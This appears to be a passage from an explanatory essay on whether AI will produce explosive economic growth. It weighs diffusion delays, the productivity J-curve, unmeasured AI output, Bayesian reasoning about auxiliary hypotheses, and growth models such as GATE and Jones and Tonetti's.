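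Suppose that people have hailed 20 technologies as transformative, that none of them visibly affected growth in its first ten years, and that three later caused booms. Someone who knew this and saw a new technology have no visible effect for ten years should still put its chance of causing a boom at three in 20, or 15%, the same as at the start. These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled the full list of failures needed to calculate real ones. The three successes show that a boom can follow weak early data, but they are no reason to expect one.

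The booms on the list were also far from explosive. If AI matched even the highest estimate for computers, growth would rise from 2% to about 4% a year.

There are serious arguments that AI will differ from earlier technologies. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, concludes from past cases that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually, but thinks AI could be a revolutionary exception if it eventually replaces human labour. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, points out that the industrial revolution's great contribution was a new way of inventing things, which raised growth in the long run rather than immediately. AI might likewise provide a new way of doing research.

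AI may also spread faster than earlier inventions. Electric motors needed wiring, a power station and often a new building, while offices can use AI through the computers and software they already have. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also do some of the installation itself, for example by writing the code that connects it to a company's records.

But AI can speed up only the parts of the process that it can do. Suppose a hospital needs six months of technical work to bring in an AI system, and another 18 months for approvals, contracts, training and changes to people's jobs. Even if AI cut the technical work to nothing, the hospital would still need 18 months. Some of the remaining obstacles are physical. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) warns that AI's spread may have to wait for new power plants and transmission lines, which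 are slow to build.

Forecasters of explosive growth can't easily use electricity's slow effect on productivity to explain a similar delay for AI. Electricity's gains were delayed because owners had to rebuild factories around a new kind of machine, whereas these forecasters usually argue that AI will replace workers. A machine that can take over a worker's job should require much less rebuilding. It is therefore inconsistent to expect both a delay as long as electricity's and explosive growth from AI workers, unless something else would delay their effect.

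### Whether slow uptake reveals missing ability

In a December 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that slow diffusion was an excuse for what AI models could not yet do. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time without first spending decades reorganising. He thought an AI that could do a whole office job would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read the company's files in minutes and an employer who had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next. Office workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies should have been eager to pay vast sums for a cheaper substitute. They were paying far less for AI, and Patel concluded that the substitute did not exist yet.

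Patel has argued that today's AI mainly lacks a person's ability to learn on the job, and that AI will become enormously more valuable when developers solve this. On his view, weak productivity data are evidence about how capable today's AI is, but little evidence about growth after AI improves.

Steam's history is on his side. Steam spread slowly while it was expensive and quickly once it was cheap, and what looks from a distance like a slow economy was mostly an unfinished engine. Even electric motors had missing abilities for a time. The cheapest and simplest kind could not easily change speed, which ruled it out for many machines. The pattern of AI use also fits, since uptake is highest in computing, where AI is particularly capable. (Computing firms are also unusually good at installing software, so this is weak evidence.)

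One reply to Patel is that the law often reserves work for people. If only a doctor may sign a prescription, an AI that prescribes better than most doctors still can't replace one until the law changes. David includes new regulations among the things a new technology has to wait for. Legal restrictions are a good explanation of slow uptake in medicine, law and banking, but they don't cover the large amount of office work that needs no licence, such as writing advertisements or answering customers' emails.

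Trust is another obstacle. An employer can dismiss or sue an employee, and has a lifetime's experience of the mistakes people make. AI makes unfamiliar mistakes, so a firm may reasonably want to watch it for a year or two before letting it handle the accounts. Patel could answer that an AI can't yet do the job if it is sometimes so badly wrong that the firm has to check everything it does. That answer is weaker for an AI that is already reliable but has no record to prove it.

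The argument that organisations adapt slowly is the closest to what happened in the factories. Much of what an employee needs to know is in colleagues' heads rather than in files, and managers designed jobs as bundles of tasks for people. Fink and colleagues note that even clearly superior technologies can spread slowly because of rigid institutions, habit and badly aligned incentives. For example, a manager whose status depends on having 40 staff has little reason to find out whether ten would be enough.

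New firms offer a test of this reply because they have no old routines to change, just as new factories had no old shafts to replace. Devine found that power companies sold electric drive more easily to firms building new plants than to those that already generated their own power. A new factory took years and a great deal of money to build, whereas a new company can start using AI on its first day. If organisation were the main obstacle, small new firms built around AI should be quickly taking customers from established ones in every unregulated industry. If the new firms are struggling with the same tasks as established ones, the obstacle is more likely to be the AI's limitations.

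The dispute is largely about how likely uptake this slow would be if AI could already replace office workers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do this, and a 95% chance of slow uptake if it can't. If they agree with Patel and put the chance of slow uptake at 10% if AI can, their estimate that it can should fall from 50% to about 10%. If they give more weight to law, trust and organisation and choose 60% instead, their estimate should fall to about 39%. Slow uptake is evidence against the ability in both cases, but it is close to decisive only with Patel's figure.

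If the obstacle is how slowly firms reorganise, most of the gains from today's AI are still to come, and productivity should keep improving for years even if the models stop getting better. If the obstacle is the models' limited ability, today's AI may never produce a boom, however long firms have to reorganise. A boom would then require better models, but it could follow them much sooner than the electricity boom followed the electric motor.

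## The productivity J-curve, unmeasured output and the risk of an untestable forecast

Reorganising a firm around AI delays the gains and distorts the productivity statistics. Statisticians count the hours that staff spend on the reorganisation but usually leave out what those hours produce. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this makes measured productivity growth too low in a new technology's early years and too high later. A graph of the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

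Someone who accepts this argument can accept the official figures and still believe that AI's gains are under way. The argument's accounting is sound, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing figure.

### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It moves five of them to a four-year project to redesign its processes around AI. The firm now makes 95 units a year with the same number of workers, so its recorded output per worker falls by 5%. But the five are producing something useful, such as new procedures and better-trained colleagues. If this is worth as much as the goods they would have made, the firm's true output is still 100. Syverson points out in his Economic Innovation Group assessment that if such employees had built an office block, the accounts would have counted it as investment.

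After four years the firm owns process capital worth 20 units, and the five workers go back to making goods. Suppose the capital never wears out and yields 10% a year, which adds two units to output.

| | Goods made | Process capital built | True output | Recorded TFP (index) | True TFP (index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each year of the redesign | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
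| Afterwards | 102 | 0 | 102 | 102 | 100 |

True TFP never changes. The firm ends up producing more because it has more capital, on which it earns an ordinary return. Statisticians can't see that capital, so they record a 2% gain in efficiency. They also record a jump of 7.4% when the redesign ends and output of goods goes from 95 to 102, although true output rises by only 2%.

Measured labour productivity is less misleading. It is too low during the redesign, so its growth is exaggerated during the recovery, but afterwards it is correct because the firm does make 102 units with 100 workers.

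If the redesign had failed, the middle row would show the same 95 units of goods and the same recorded TFP. Only the final row would differ, with output returning to 100 instead of rising to 102. During the dip, the official figures are the same whether a firm is building something valuable or wasting its employees' time.

### When the error changes sign

In a whole economy, some firms are starting to reorganise while others are finishing. The net error in TFP growth is approximately

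error = *b* × (growth of intangible capital) − *a* × (growth of intangible investment)

Here *a* is unrecorded investment and *b* is the yearly income from the unrecorded capital, both as shares of recorded output. If the error is negative, the official figure for TFP growth is too low. The next table uses invented figures.

| Stage | *a* | Growth of investment | *b* | Growth of capital | Error, in points |
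|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 30% | 1% | 20% | −0.4 |
| Late | 4% | 2% | 5% | 10% | +0.4 |
| Settled | 4% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 0.0 |

High but steady spending on reorganisation barely affects measured growth, because the error depends on how fast the spending rises. For measured US growth to be one percentage point too low every year, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion, each year. After four years it would be $1.2 trillion a year higher than at the start. By comparison, Fortune (2026) reported in March that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $667 billion in 2026, and statisticians record most such spending. An error of two-tenths of a point would require unrecorded investment to rise by only about $60 billion each year, which is much easier to believe.

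The total error in measured productivity may have been large for an earlier technology, computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level, after adjusting for intangibles connected with computer hardware and software. Nobody can observe these intangibles directly, so the researchers inferred their value from the stock market. If owning $1 million of computers raises a firm's market value by $3 million, they treat the extra $2 million as the value of unrecorded processes and skills.

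The estimate therefore assumes that share prices are roughly right and that the extra value comes from intangible investment. But a firm with a near-monopoly or excellent managers might both buy more computers and be worth more. Even if the 15.9% is correct, it built up over decades. Spread over 30 years, it comes to an error of about half a percentage point a year, which could hide a modest AI boom.

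There is some direct evidence of a dip and recovery. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that most firms that adopted industrial AI suffered disrupted production at first and improved later. It argues that AI-assisted programming is now at the bottom of the same curve, because programmers have the tools but have not yet learned to specify and check the work properly. But a disrupted factory actually loses output, while the dip in the accounting example appears only in the recorded figures. Finding a J shape in a firm's figures therefore does not show how much of it comes from unrecorded investment.

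### AI output that the accounts leave out

A separate argument is that AI already produces far more than the national accounts record. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure US AI production directly. They start from the electricity that AI data centres use, work out how many hours each type of chip ran, and multiply those hours by the chip's rental price. This puts the value of AI computing at $37 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025. They assume that half the computing went on training models and half on inference, or running finished models to answer requests.

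They then treat the AI sector as an island that sells services to the human economy and imports electricity and labour from it. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of its training work and services minus those imports. For 2025, that is $110 billion of training work plus $164 billion of services, minus $23 billion of imports, or about $250 billion, which is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

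Adjusting for quality makes the numbers much bigger. For a fixed level of performance on standard tests, the price of AI per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) fell by about 97% a year. Models also gave longer answers, so Korinek and McKelvey put the effective fall at 94% a year, which means a dollar bought about 16 times as much inference as a year earlier. For training, they assume that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year.

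| US "AI GDP", $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At current prices | 42 | 102 | 251 |
| Adjusted for quality, in 2023 dollars | 42 | 1,132 | 31,213 |

The last figure is about the size of the entire US economy, but AI plainly did not benefit Americans in 2025 as much as all their other work combined. At these rates, if a dollar bought one AI summary in 2023, it would buy about 250 in 2025. That is 250 times as much output in the adjusted figures, but few people would get 250 times the benefit. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test performance and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

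Much of this output would also cancel out in GDP, which counts final products. Suppose a law firm buys $10 of AI services and sells advice to a family for $100. GDP includes the $100. If statisticians fail to notice that the $10 now buys 16 times as much AI, they underestimate the AI company's output and the law firm's inputs by the same amount, so GDP is unaffected. Measured GDP growth is wrong only if they also miss an improvement in the advice, or if the AI goes directly to consumers, to foreign buyers or into investment.

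Korinek and McKelvey calculate that unrecorded quality gains would have added at most two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025, if the gains had passed fully into final output. They do not believe the gains did so, and say the measurement error is not yet large enough to change the headline figures much. Earlier research on the internet and digital services similarly found that GDP missed some of their value, but too little to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004.

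They expect AI to become a harder case because the benefits of earlier technologies depended on people, whose time and attention are limited. If AI replaced workers, that limit would weaken. But buyers would then compare the price of AI with wages instead of with last year's AI, so its price might stop collapsing and its growth would show up in ordinary GDP, possibly suddenly. Explosive growth from AI workers, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, should therefore be easier to see in the national accounts than growth from today's cheap chatbots.

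### How much growth could be missing

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, list other places where official statistics could miss AI's effects:

- **Free services.** OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying subscribers in May 2025, out of roughly 400 million weekly users. Household consumption in the national accounts leaves out what the others received.
- **Quality.** Statisticians often measure health care by its cost or revenue, so a more accurate diagnosis at the same price may not count as more output.
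- **Public services.** Many countries value these by what they cost, which means that a school teaching better with the same staff shows no gain.
- **Time at home.** GDP excludes unpaid housework and life administration, so it also excludes any hours that AI saves on them.

They also note that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy, and that better scheduling or stock control appears only as unexplained TFP growth. The statistics therefore still include the productivity growth but do not show AI's role in it.

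Measured output can fall while people become better off. If a free chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless, the patient avoids paying for an appointment and GDP is lower. Measurement errors can also overstate AI's benefits. A company that replaces its helpline with a worse chatbot may record higher productivity while its customers get poorer service. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) notes that his projections for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, ignore possible declines in product quality.

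A rough calculation shows how much growth these gaps could hide. If 200 million Americans each received $50 a month of uncounted value from free AI, the total would be $120 billion a year, or about 0.4% of GDP. If all of that value had appeared over four years, annual growth would have been about 0.1 points higher than recorded, and even ten times as much value would have added only about one point a year.

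For true growth of 30% a year to be measured as 2%, the missing output would have to be enormous. If all of it were in the quarter of GDP that the business productivity figures leave out, output there would have to more than double in a year without anyone recording it. If it were all unrecorded investment, that investment would make up 22% of true output after one year, 38% after two and 52% after three.

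So unmeasured output could easily hide a gain as small as the one Acemoglu expects, and perhaps one as large as Goldman Sachs expects, but it could not hide explosive growth. The J-curve does not explain how growth could become explosive either. In the example, the firm invested 20% of a year's output and its output rose by 2%, a return of 10% a year. To double its output, the same investment would have needed to return 500% a year.

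### A delay that can explain any figures

Syverson writes in the Economic Innovation Group assessment that even if productivity growth stays slow while AI is widely used, this is "not an indication" that AI has no effect, because the effect may be unmeasured now and appear later. He adds that for earlier technologies, productivity statistics could understate the effect for well beyond a decade.

Taken literally, this conflicts with his view that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer productivity keeps growing quickly. If fast growth is evidence of an effect from AI, then by Stephens's proof slow growth has to be evidence against one, though it may be very weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a few years of slow growth is 80% if AI is having an unmeasured effect and 95% if it is having none. Seeing slow growth should then lower someone's belief in the effect from 50% to 46%. Syverson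 would be right to say that slow growth does not disprove an effect, but it is still some evidence against one.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) presents the J-curve as the "definitive answer" to people who ask where the financial returns on AI are, saying that the returns exist but are late. A company with a worthless AI project could say the same, so this answer alone can't show that the returns are real.

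A claim about delay is what philosophers call an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that a theory needs before it predicts anything observable. The claim that AI will greatly raise productivity can't predict the figures for 2026 without assumptions about how quickly firms adapt and how well statisticians record the gains. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which. A believer can therefore always keep the theory by assuming a longer delay.

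Sometimes this is the right thing to do. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's replaced it. Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to argue that auxiliary hypotheses can lead to discoveries as well as protect bad theories.

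Strevens worked out how to share the blame in a 2001 paper, *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*. Let *h* be the theory and *a* the auxiliary hypothesis. If the evidence rules out the two being true together and has no other bearing on them, the new probability of the theory is

P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* | *h*)] / [1 − P(*h*) × P(*a* | *h*)]

Suppose the theory is that today's AI can raise annual productivity growth by five percentage points, and the auxiliary assumption is that any such gain would arrive within four years. Four years pass without the gain. If the two claims are independent, their probabilities change as follows.

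| Theory, before | Short delay, before | Theory, after | Short delay, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% | 11% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% |

Both claims always lose some probability, and the one that was less credible beforehand loses more. Someone who was almost sure of the theory can reasonably put most of the blame on the delay, as astronomers did with Uranus. But an optimist who was also confident that gains would come quickly has to give up most of that optimism.

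The theory and the claim of a short delay are probably not independent for AI. Strevens himself calls independence "a rather tendentious assumption". An AI that could take over whole jobs should need less reorganisation, so a short delay is more likely if the theory is true. If the chance of a short delay given the theory is 80% instead of 50%, weak productivity evidence lowers the theory's probability from 50% to 17%, rather than to 33%. People with the most ambitious view of AI's abilities can therefore attribute less of the weak productivity to firms being slow to reorganise.

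### What would make the delay testable

Scientists can test an auxiliary hypothesis separately from the theory it protects. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that such tests can help scientists choose which claim to give up. Neptune was a good explanation for Uranus's irregular orbit because astronomers could look for the planet with a telescope. A claim that AI's productivity gains are delayed needs a similar separate test.

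A forecaster can make a prediction of delayed gains testable by setting a maximum delay in advance, such as "within ten years". "Well beyond a decade" sets no date by which the prediction would have failed. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* contains both kinds of claim. It cites delays of 20 to 30 years for major technologies, but in its own model a firm's costs fall mainly in the first 12 to 18 months and the benefits emerge over 24 to 42 months. On that schedule, a firm that began in January 2023 should have seen most of the benefits by the middle of 2026. If most such firms have gained nothing, the model is wrong, even if earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity.

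If unrecorded investment is holding down the productivity figures, firms that use AI heavily should also be spending unusually large amounts on training and on redesigning their routines, and recorded productivity should dip most where that spending is rising fastest. Time records and training budgets could show whether this is happening. If firms are just adding chatbots to their existing routines, there is no unrecorded investment to raise productivity later.

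If the J-curve theory is right, firms that finished reorganising first should improve first, and recorded TFP growth should then overstate true growth. Figures that stay flat at firms that finished years ago would not fit the theory. A rise in productivity alone would be weak support, since many other things can cause one, but a rise that tracked each firm's earlier spending would be much harder to explain in another way.

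### Predictions for 2027 and 2032

Goldman Sachs said in advance when it expected AI to raise US growth. Advisor Perspectives reported in October 2023 that the bank expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. These figures are much lower than the bank's better-known estimate of 1.5 points a year for productivity growth. Goldman Sachs explains that its economists added less to their GDP forecast because it already allowed for new technology and because underlying productivity growth had been slowing.

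A year later Joseph Briggs, one of the forecast's two main writers, told Goldman Sachs's website that the lack of gains had not changed the forecast, since it assumed no boost before 2027. The bank was still giving that date when Fortune (2025) reported on its work in March 2025. Citing this delay is fair because Goldman Sachs announced it in advance, so the forecast led people to expect ordinary figures up to 2026.

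In 2023 Goldman Sachs also forecast the order of events, expecting AI investment of around $200 billion worldwide by 2025, before any major gain in productivity. Investment was higher than expected. Figures in Fortune's March 2026 report imply that the largest cloud companies alone invested about $410 billion in 2025, much of it for AI. This supports the proposed sequence only weakly, because heavy investment would also come before a bust.

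The figures for 2027 will hardly test the forecast, because setting a date helps only if the predicted change is large enough to detect by then. Under the two-standard-error test, a lasting rise of 0.1 points would take about 900 years to detect, and a rise of 0.4 points would take 56 years.

Goldman Sachs's claim about adoption offers a better test. The bank says that the gains from electric motors and personal computers appeared in national data only after about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. If AI passes that point and productivity still does not improve, the bank will have to explain why. But the test depends on what counts as adoption. AI is only halfway to that point by the Census Bureau's count of firms, but has just passed it by Gallup's count of employees who ever use it at work. A forecaster who has not chosen a measure beforehand can cite the Gallup figure to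 claim that a boom is due, then cite the Census figure to explain why it has not come.

Arnon gives a more detailed timetable, based partly on how fast personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread.

| Year | AI's addition to US TFP growth, in points |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 0.18 |
| 2032 (peak) | 0.20 |
| End of the 2030s | about 0.1 |
| Long run | just under 0.04 |

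Economists could not detect the effect Arnon forecasts in national data, even at its peak, so ordinary growth figures will never refute his forecast. A boom would refute it. If TFP growth rose by two percentage points in the early 2030s and the rise clearly came from AI, Arnon's estimate would be about ten times too low. Ordinary figures can refute a forecast of explosive growth by a stated year, and a boom would support it. Ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with both Arnon's timetable and an explosion in the 2030s, but another ten years of it would refute only the forecast of an explosion.

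Forecasters of explosive growth could make an equally clear commitment. For example, one might predict that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030 and that US output per hour will be growing by at least 10% a year by 2035. Growth that fast would stand out within a year, and none of the gaps in the statistics is large enough to hide it. That forecaster could fairly call the 2026 figures almost irrelevant, but would have to give up the forecast in 2036 if productivity were still growing by 2% a year.

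## Growth paths that start slowly, and what they predict for the early years

Someone who forecasts growth of 10% a year in 2035 can dismiss the 2026 figures only if growth would still look ordinary nine years before the boom. That depends on what they expect to cause the boom. In some theories of explosive growth, hardly anything changes for decades before growth accelerates. In others, growth passes 10% almost at once, so ordinary data already count heavily against them.

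### How growth could feed on itself

Each machine added to an economy normally brings a smaller gain than the last, because machines need people to work with them. A bakery with two bakers and ten ovens gets little from an eleventh oven. A machine that could do a worker's whole job would remove this limit. Suppose such a machine costs $50,000 and produces $100,000 of output a year. If its owner spends a fifth of that output on more machines, each machine pays for 0.4 of a new one every year. If 5% of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 35% a year, and output grows with it.

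Growth depends heavily on the price of the machine. At $250,000 each, the same calculation gives growth of only 3% a year. At that price, the calculation uses roughly the proportions that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume for the United States today: capital worth 2.5 years of output, a fifth of output invested, and 5% of capital wearing out each year. So replacing workers does not bring growth of 30% a year unless the replacements are also cheap or people invest far more than they do now.

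Research adds another loop, in which higher output funds more research, research improves the machines, and better machines raise output again. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against this loop. In a review of the theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

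Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. In their simplest equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power Φ − 1. If Φ is 1, growth stays steady. If Φ is above 1, growth rises as the economy gets larger, and the equation gives a date on which output becomes infinite. (Real output can't, so by that date something the equation omits, such as a shortage of energy, must have stepped in.) If growth starts at *g*₀ and the explosion is *T* years away, growth after *t* years is

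*g*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*), where *T* = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × *g*₀)

Growth on this path takes half the period to double. If it starts at 2%, it is 4% at the halfway point and 8% at three-quarters, and it passes 30% only in the last fifteenth of the period. The next table assumes that the feedback began at the end of 2022. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable four years of exactly 2% growth would be under steady growth than on the explosive path. The ratio assumes the usual yearly swings of 1.5 percentage points.

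| Explosion at the end of | Growth during 2026 | Likelihood ratio against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.9% | 11 |
| 2030 | 3.6% | 2.2 |
| 2042 | 2.4% | 1.07 |
| 2062 | 2.2% | 1.01 |

Even if explosive growth were only two years away, its effect on productivity so far would be fairly modest. Someone who started out thinking an explosion in 2028 was as likely as steady growth should now give it a probability of about 8%, which is much lower but doesn't rule it out. The productivity figures are almost no help in judging whether an explosion will come in 2042.

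### What bottleneck tasks do to output

A bottleneck task is one that still needs people and limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. Even if mixing and baking cost nothing, a bakery can sell only as many loaves as its drivers can deliver. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

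The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another, and so determines how tight a bottleneck is. At 0, an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits total output. At 1 or above, there is no bottleneck, and an unlimited supply of a single task would be enough to make output infinite. Most economists who model AI this way choose a value between 0 and 1.

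Suppose that people do all the tasks to begin with, spread evenly over them. Then a share *f* of the tasks becomes free, and all the workers who did them move to the rest. Output is multiplied by

(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − *s*))

Two effects produce this result. The free tasks no longer limit production, which multiplies output by (1 − *f*)^(−*s*/(1 − *s*)). Each remaining task also has 1/(1 − *f*) times as many workers. If *s* is 0.5 and half the tasks become free, the first effect doubles output and the extra workers double it again.

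| Share of tasks that become free | *s* = 0.5, workers move | *s* = 0.5, workers don't move | *s* = 0.2, workers move | *s* = 0.2, workers don't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |

Sceptics often quote calculations that assume workers don't change jobs. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of US output and find that unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if *s* is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation, also by Charles Jones, in which AI takes over half of all the inputs to production and output rises by just 19%. The formula gives that figure when *s* is 0.2 and the displaced workers produce nothing. If they found other work, output would more than double. The 19% figure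 is therefore a reasonable guide to the first year or two, before people have changed jobs, but a poor guide to the twenty years after that.

Bottlenecks alone do not guarantee a slow start. If *s* is 0.5 and AI makes another 5% of the original tasks free each year, output grows by 11% in the first year from this cause alone. Growth reaches 21% in the tenth year and 125% in the eighteenth, because each further 5% is a larger share of the remaining tasks. US productivity has not grown nearly this fast, so anyone who believes in this mechanism has to explain why it has started more slowly.

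One explanation is that automation is slow. If AI automated a quarter of a percentage point of tasks a year, it would add only half a point to growth at first. Another is that AI somewhat reduces the labour tasks need instead of eliminating it. If a twentieth of all tasks took 20% less labour, output would rise by about 1%. A third is that many firms adopt AI late. An 11% gain at a tenth of firms adds about 1% to total output. The last two columns of the table show a fourth possibility, in which *s* is 0.2 and workers do not move to other tasks. Automating even 5% of tasks a year would then add only 1.3 points to growth, which ordinary swings could hide. But the workers whose tasks were automated would be either unemployed, which low US unemployment makes unlikely, or paid to do nothing.

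Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. With their *s* of 0.3, the formula implies that this much automation would multiply output about sixfold over the 73 years, or 2.5% a year. That is slightly faster than US output per hour grew, as we would expect from a formula in which machines are free. Ordinary growth already includes a great deal of automation, so AI will raise growth only if it takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

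The 33% and 81% figures are shaky, however. Jones and Tonetti got them by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. They call the measurement "heroic". They estimate that in private business, machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. When they halve the rate of automation, that falls to at least 0.1.

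### A gain that doubles every year

A boom could also start from almost nothing and grow at a steady rate. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year of use, and the addition doubles every year after that. A second path starts the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1.5 points, the boost that Goldman Sachs expects.

| Years after the start | Addition that keeps doubling, in points | Addition that levels off, in points | Probability of the doubling path |
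|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 1.2 | under 0.1% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | close to 0 |

The last column assumes someone who starts out thinking the two paths equally likely and then sees growth follow the one that levels off. In the first three years, they learn almost nothing about which path is right. The doubling addition stays within normal yearly swings for about four years, and by the sixth year it is clear which path growth is following. Detecting a lasting rise of fixed size can take decades, but a rise that keeps doubling soon exceeds any noise in the data.

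If AI added 0.1 points in 2023 and its contribution doubles every year, it should add 0.8 points in 2026. The American figures are compatible with a contribution of 0.8 points, but equally compatible with 0.5, so they don't yet count against the doubling path. By 2030 the path predicts 12.8 points, so weak figures then would count against it.

The early figures don't favour the doubling path either. Early on, the effect of any technology that spreads gradually and then runs out of new uses will look as if it could keep doubling forever. Computers' contribution to US growth peaked at about 1.9 points. A forecaster who expects 12.8 points from AI needs a reason from outside the growth statistics, such as a trend in what AI can do, to think the doubling will continue.

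### From immediate booms to 75 quiet years

The research group Epoch AI built its GATE model to connect spending on AI with growth of the world economy. In *GATE* (2025), investment buys chips and research, which together determine how much useful computing AI developers have. That computing determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. Their work raises output, and the economy invests part of that output in more AI. An imaginary planner who foresees the results chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

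With its standard settings, GATE produces rapid growth from the start. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and reaches 23% in 2027, a figure they consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 60 times what the largest American cloud companies invested that year.

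Epoch AI therefore added three optional assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, the model still gives growth of 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth near full automation. Potlogea and Ho admit that the more of these assumptions they add, the more they may be forcing the model towards the answer they want.

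The standard version of GATE has failed as a forecast for the mid-2020s, and ordinary data should count heavily against it. The failure is weaker evidence against the feedback loop between output and AI investment, because the error may come from assuming a planner with perfect foresight. GATE also leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI and the difficulty of building robots, which would slow growth, and AI's help with research outside computing, which would speed it up.

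Its predictions about shares of tasks are easier to test than its dates. The shares count tasks that AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If growth were still 3% when researchers agreed that AI could do 40% of the world's work, even the version that includes factors that slow growth would be wrong.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also leads to new ideas and new ideas to more automation, but growth speeds up very slowly at first. When they assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth per person rises from 2.0% a year in 2020 to 2.5% in 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

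Jones and Tonetti run this version in three ways. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth finally falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. All three give the same growth for the first 75 years. If this model is right, we can't tell from ordinary growth figures in 2026, or from the figures for 2090, whether growth will eventually explode or stagnate.

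The faster version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth is higher than in the historical version because automation is faster. The share of tasks that people still do shrinks by 4% a year instead of 1.7%, which raises Φ from about 1 to about 2.

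But the faster version begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, twice the real figure. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives newer results, presented in May, in which growth begins at 4.7% and reaches 13% by 2040. The United States has not been on that path in the 2020s. A defender could move the starting date to whenever machines in general begin to improve like computers, but would then need evidence that this improvement had begun.

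Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about what will remain scarce. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that could need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth depends on. After that, growth would still be limited by shortages of things like energy, but an economy can expand its energy supply much faster than its population. On this view, growth is at least 30% a year by 2040.

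Historical data can't settle this dispute, because Jones and Tonetti's sources end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI had much effect on work. Productivity in 2026 can't settle it either, because both sides expect people to remain the bottleneck until robots are good enough, and so they expect similar figures now. Their forecasts differ sharply for the early 2030s, and we should be able to tell who is right from progress in robotics before we can tell from growth.

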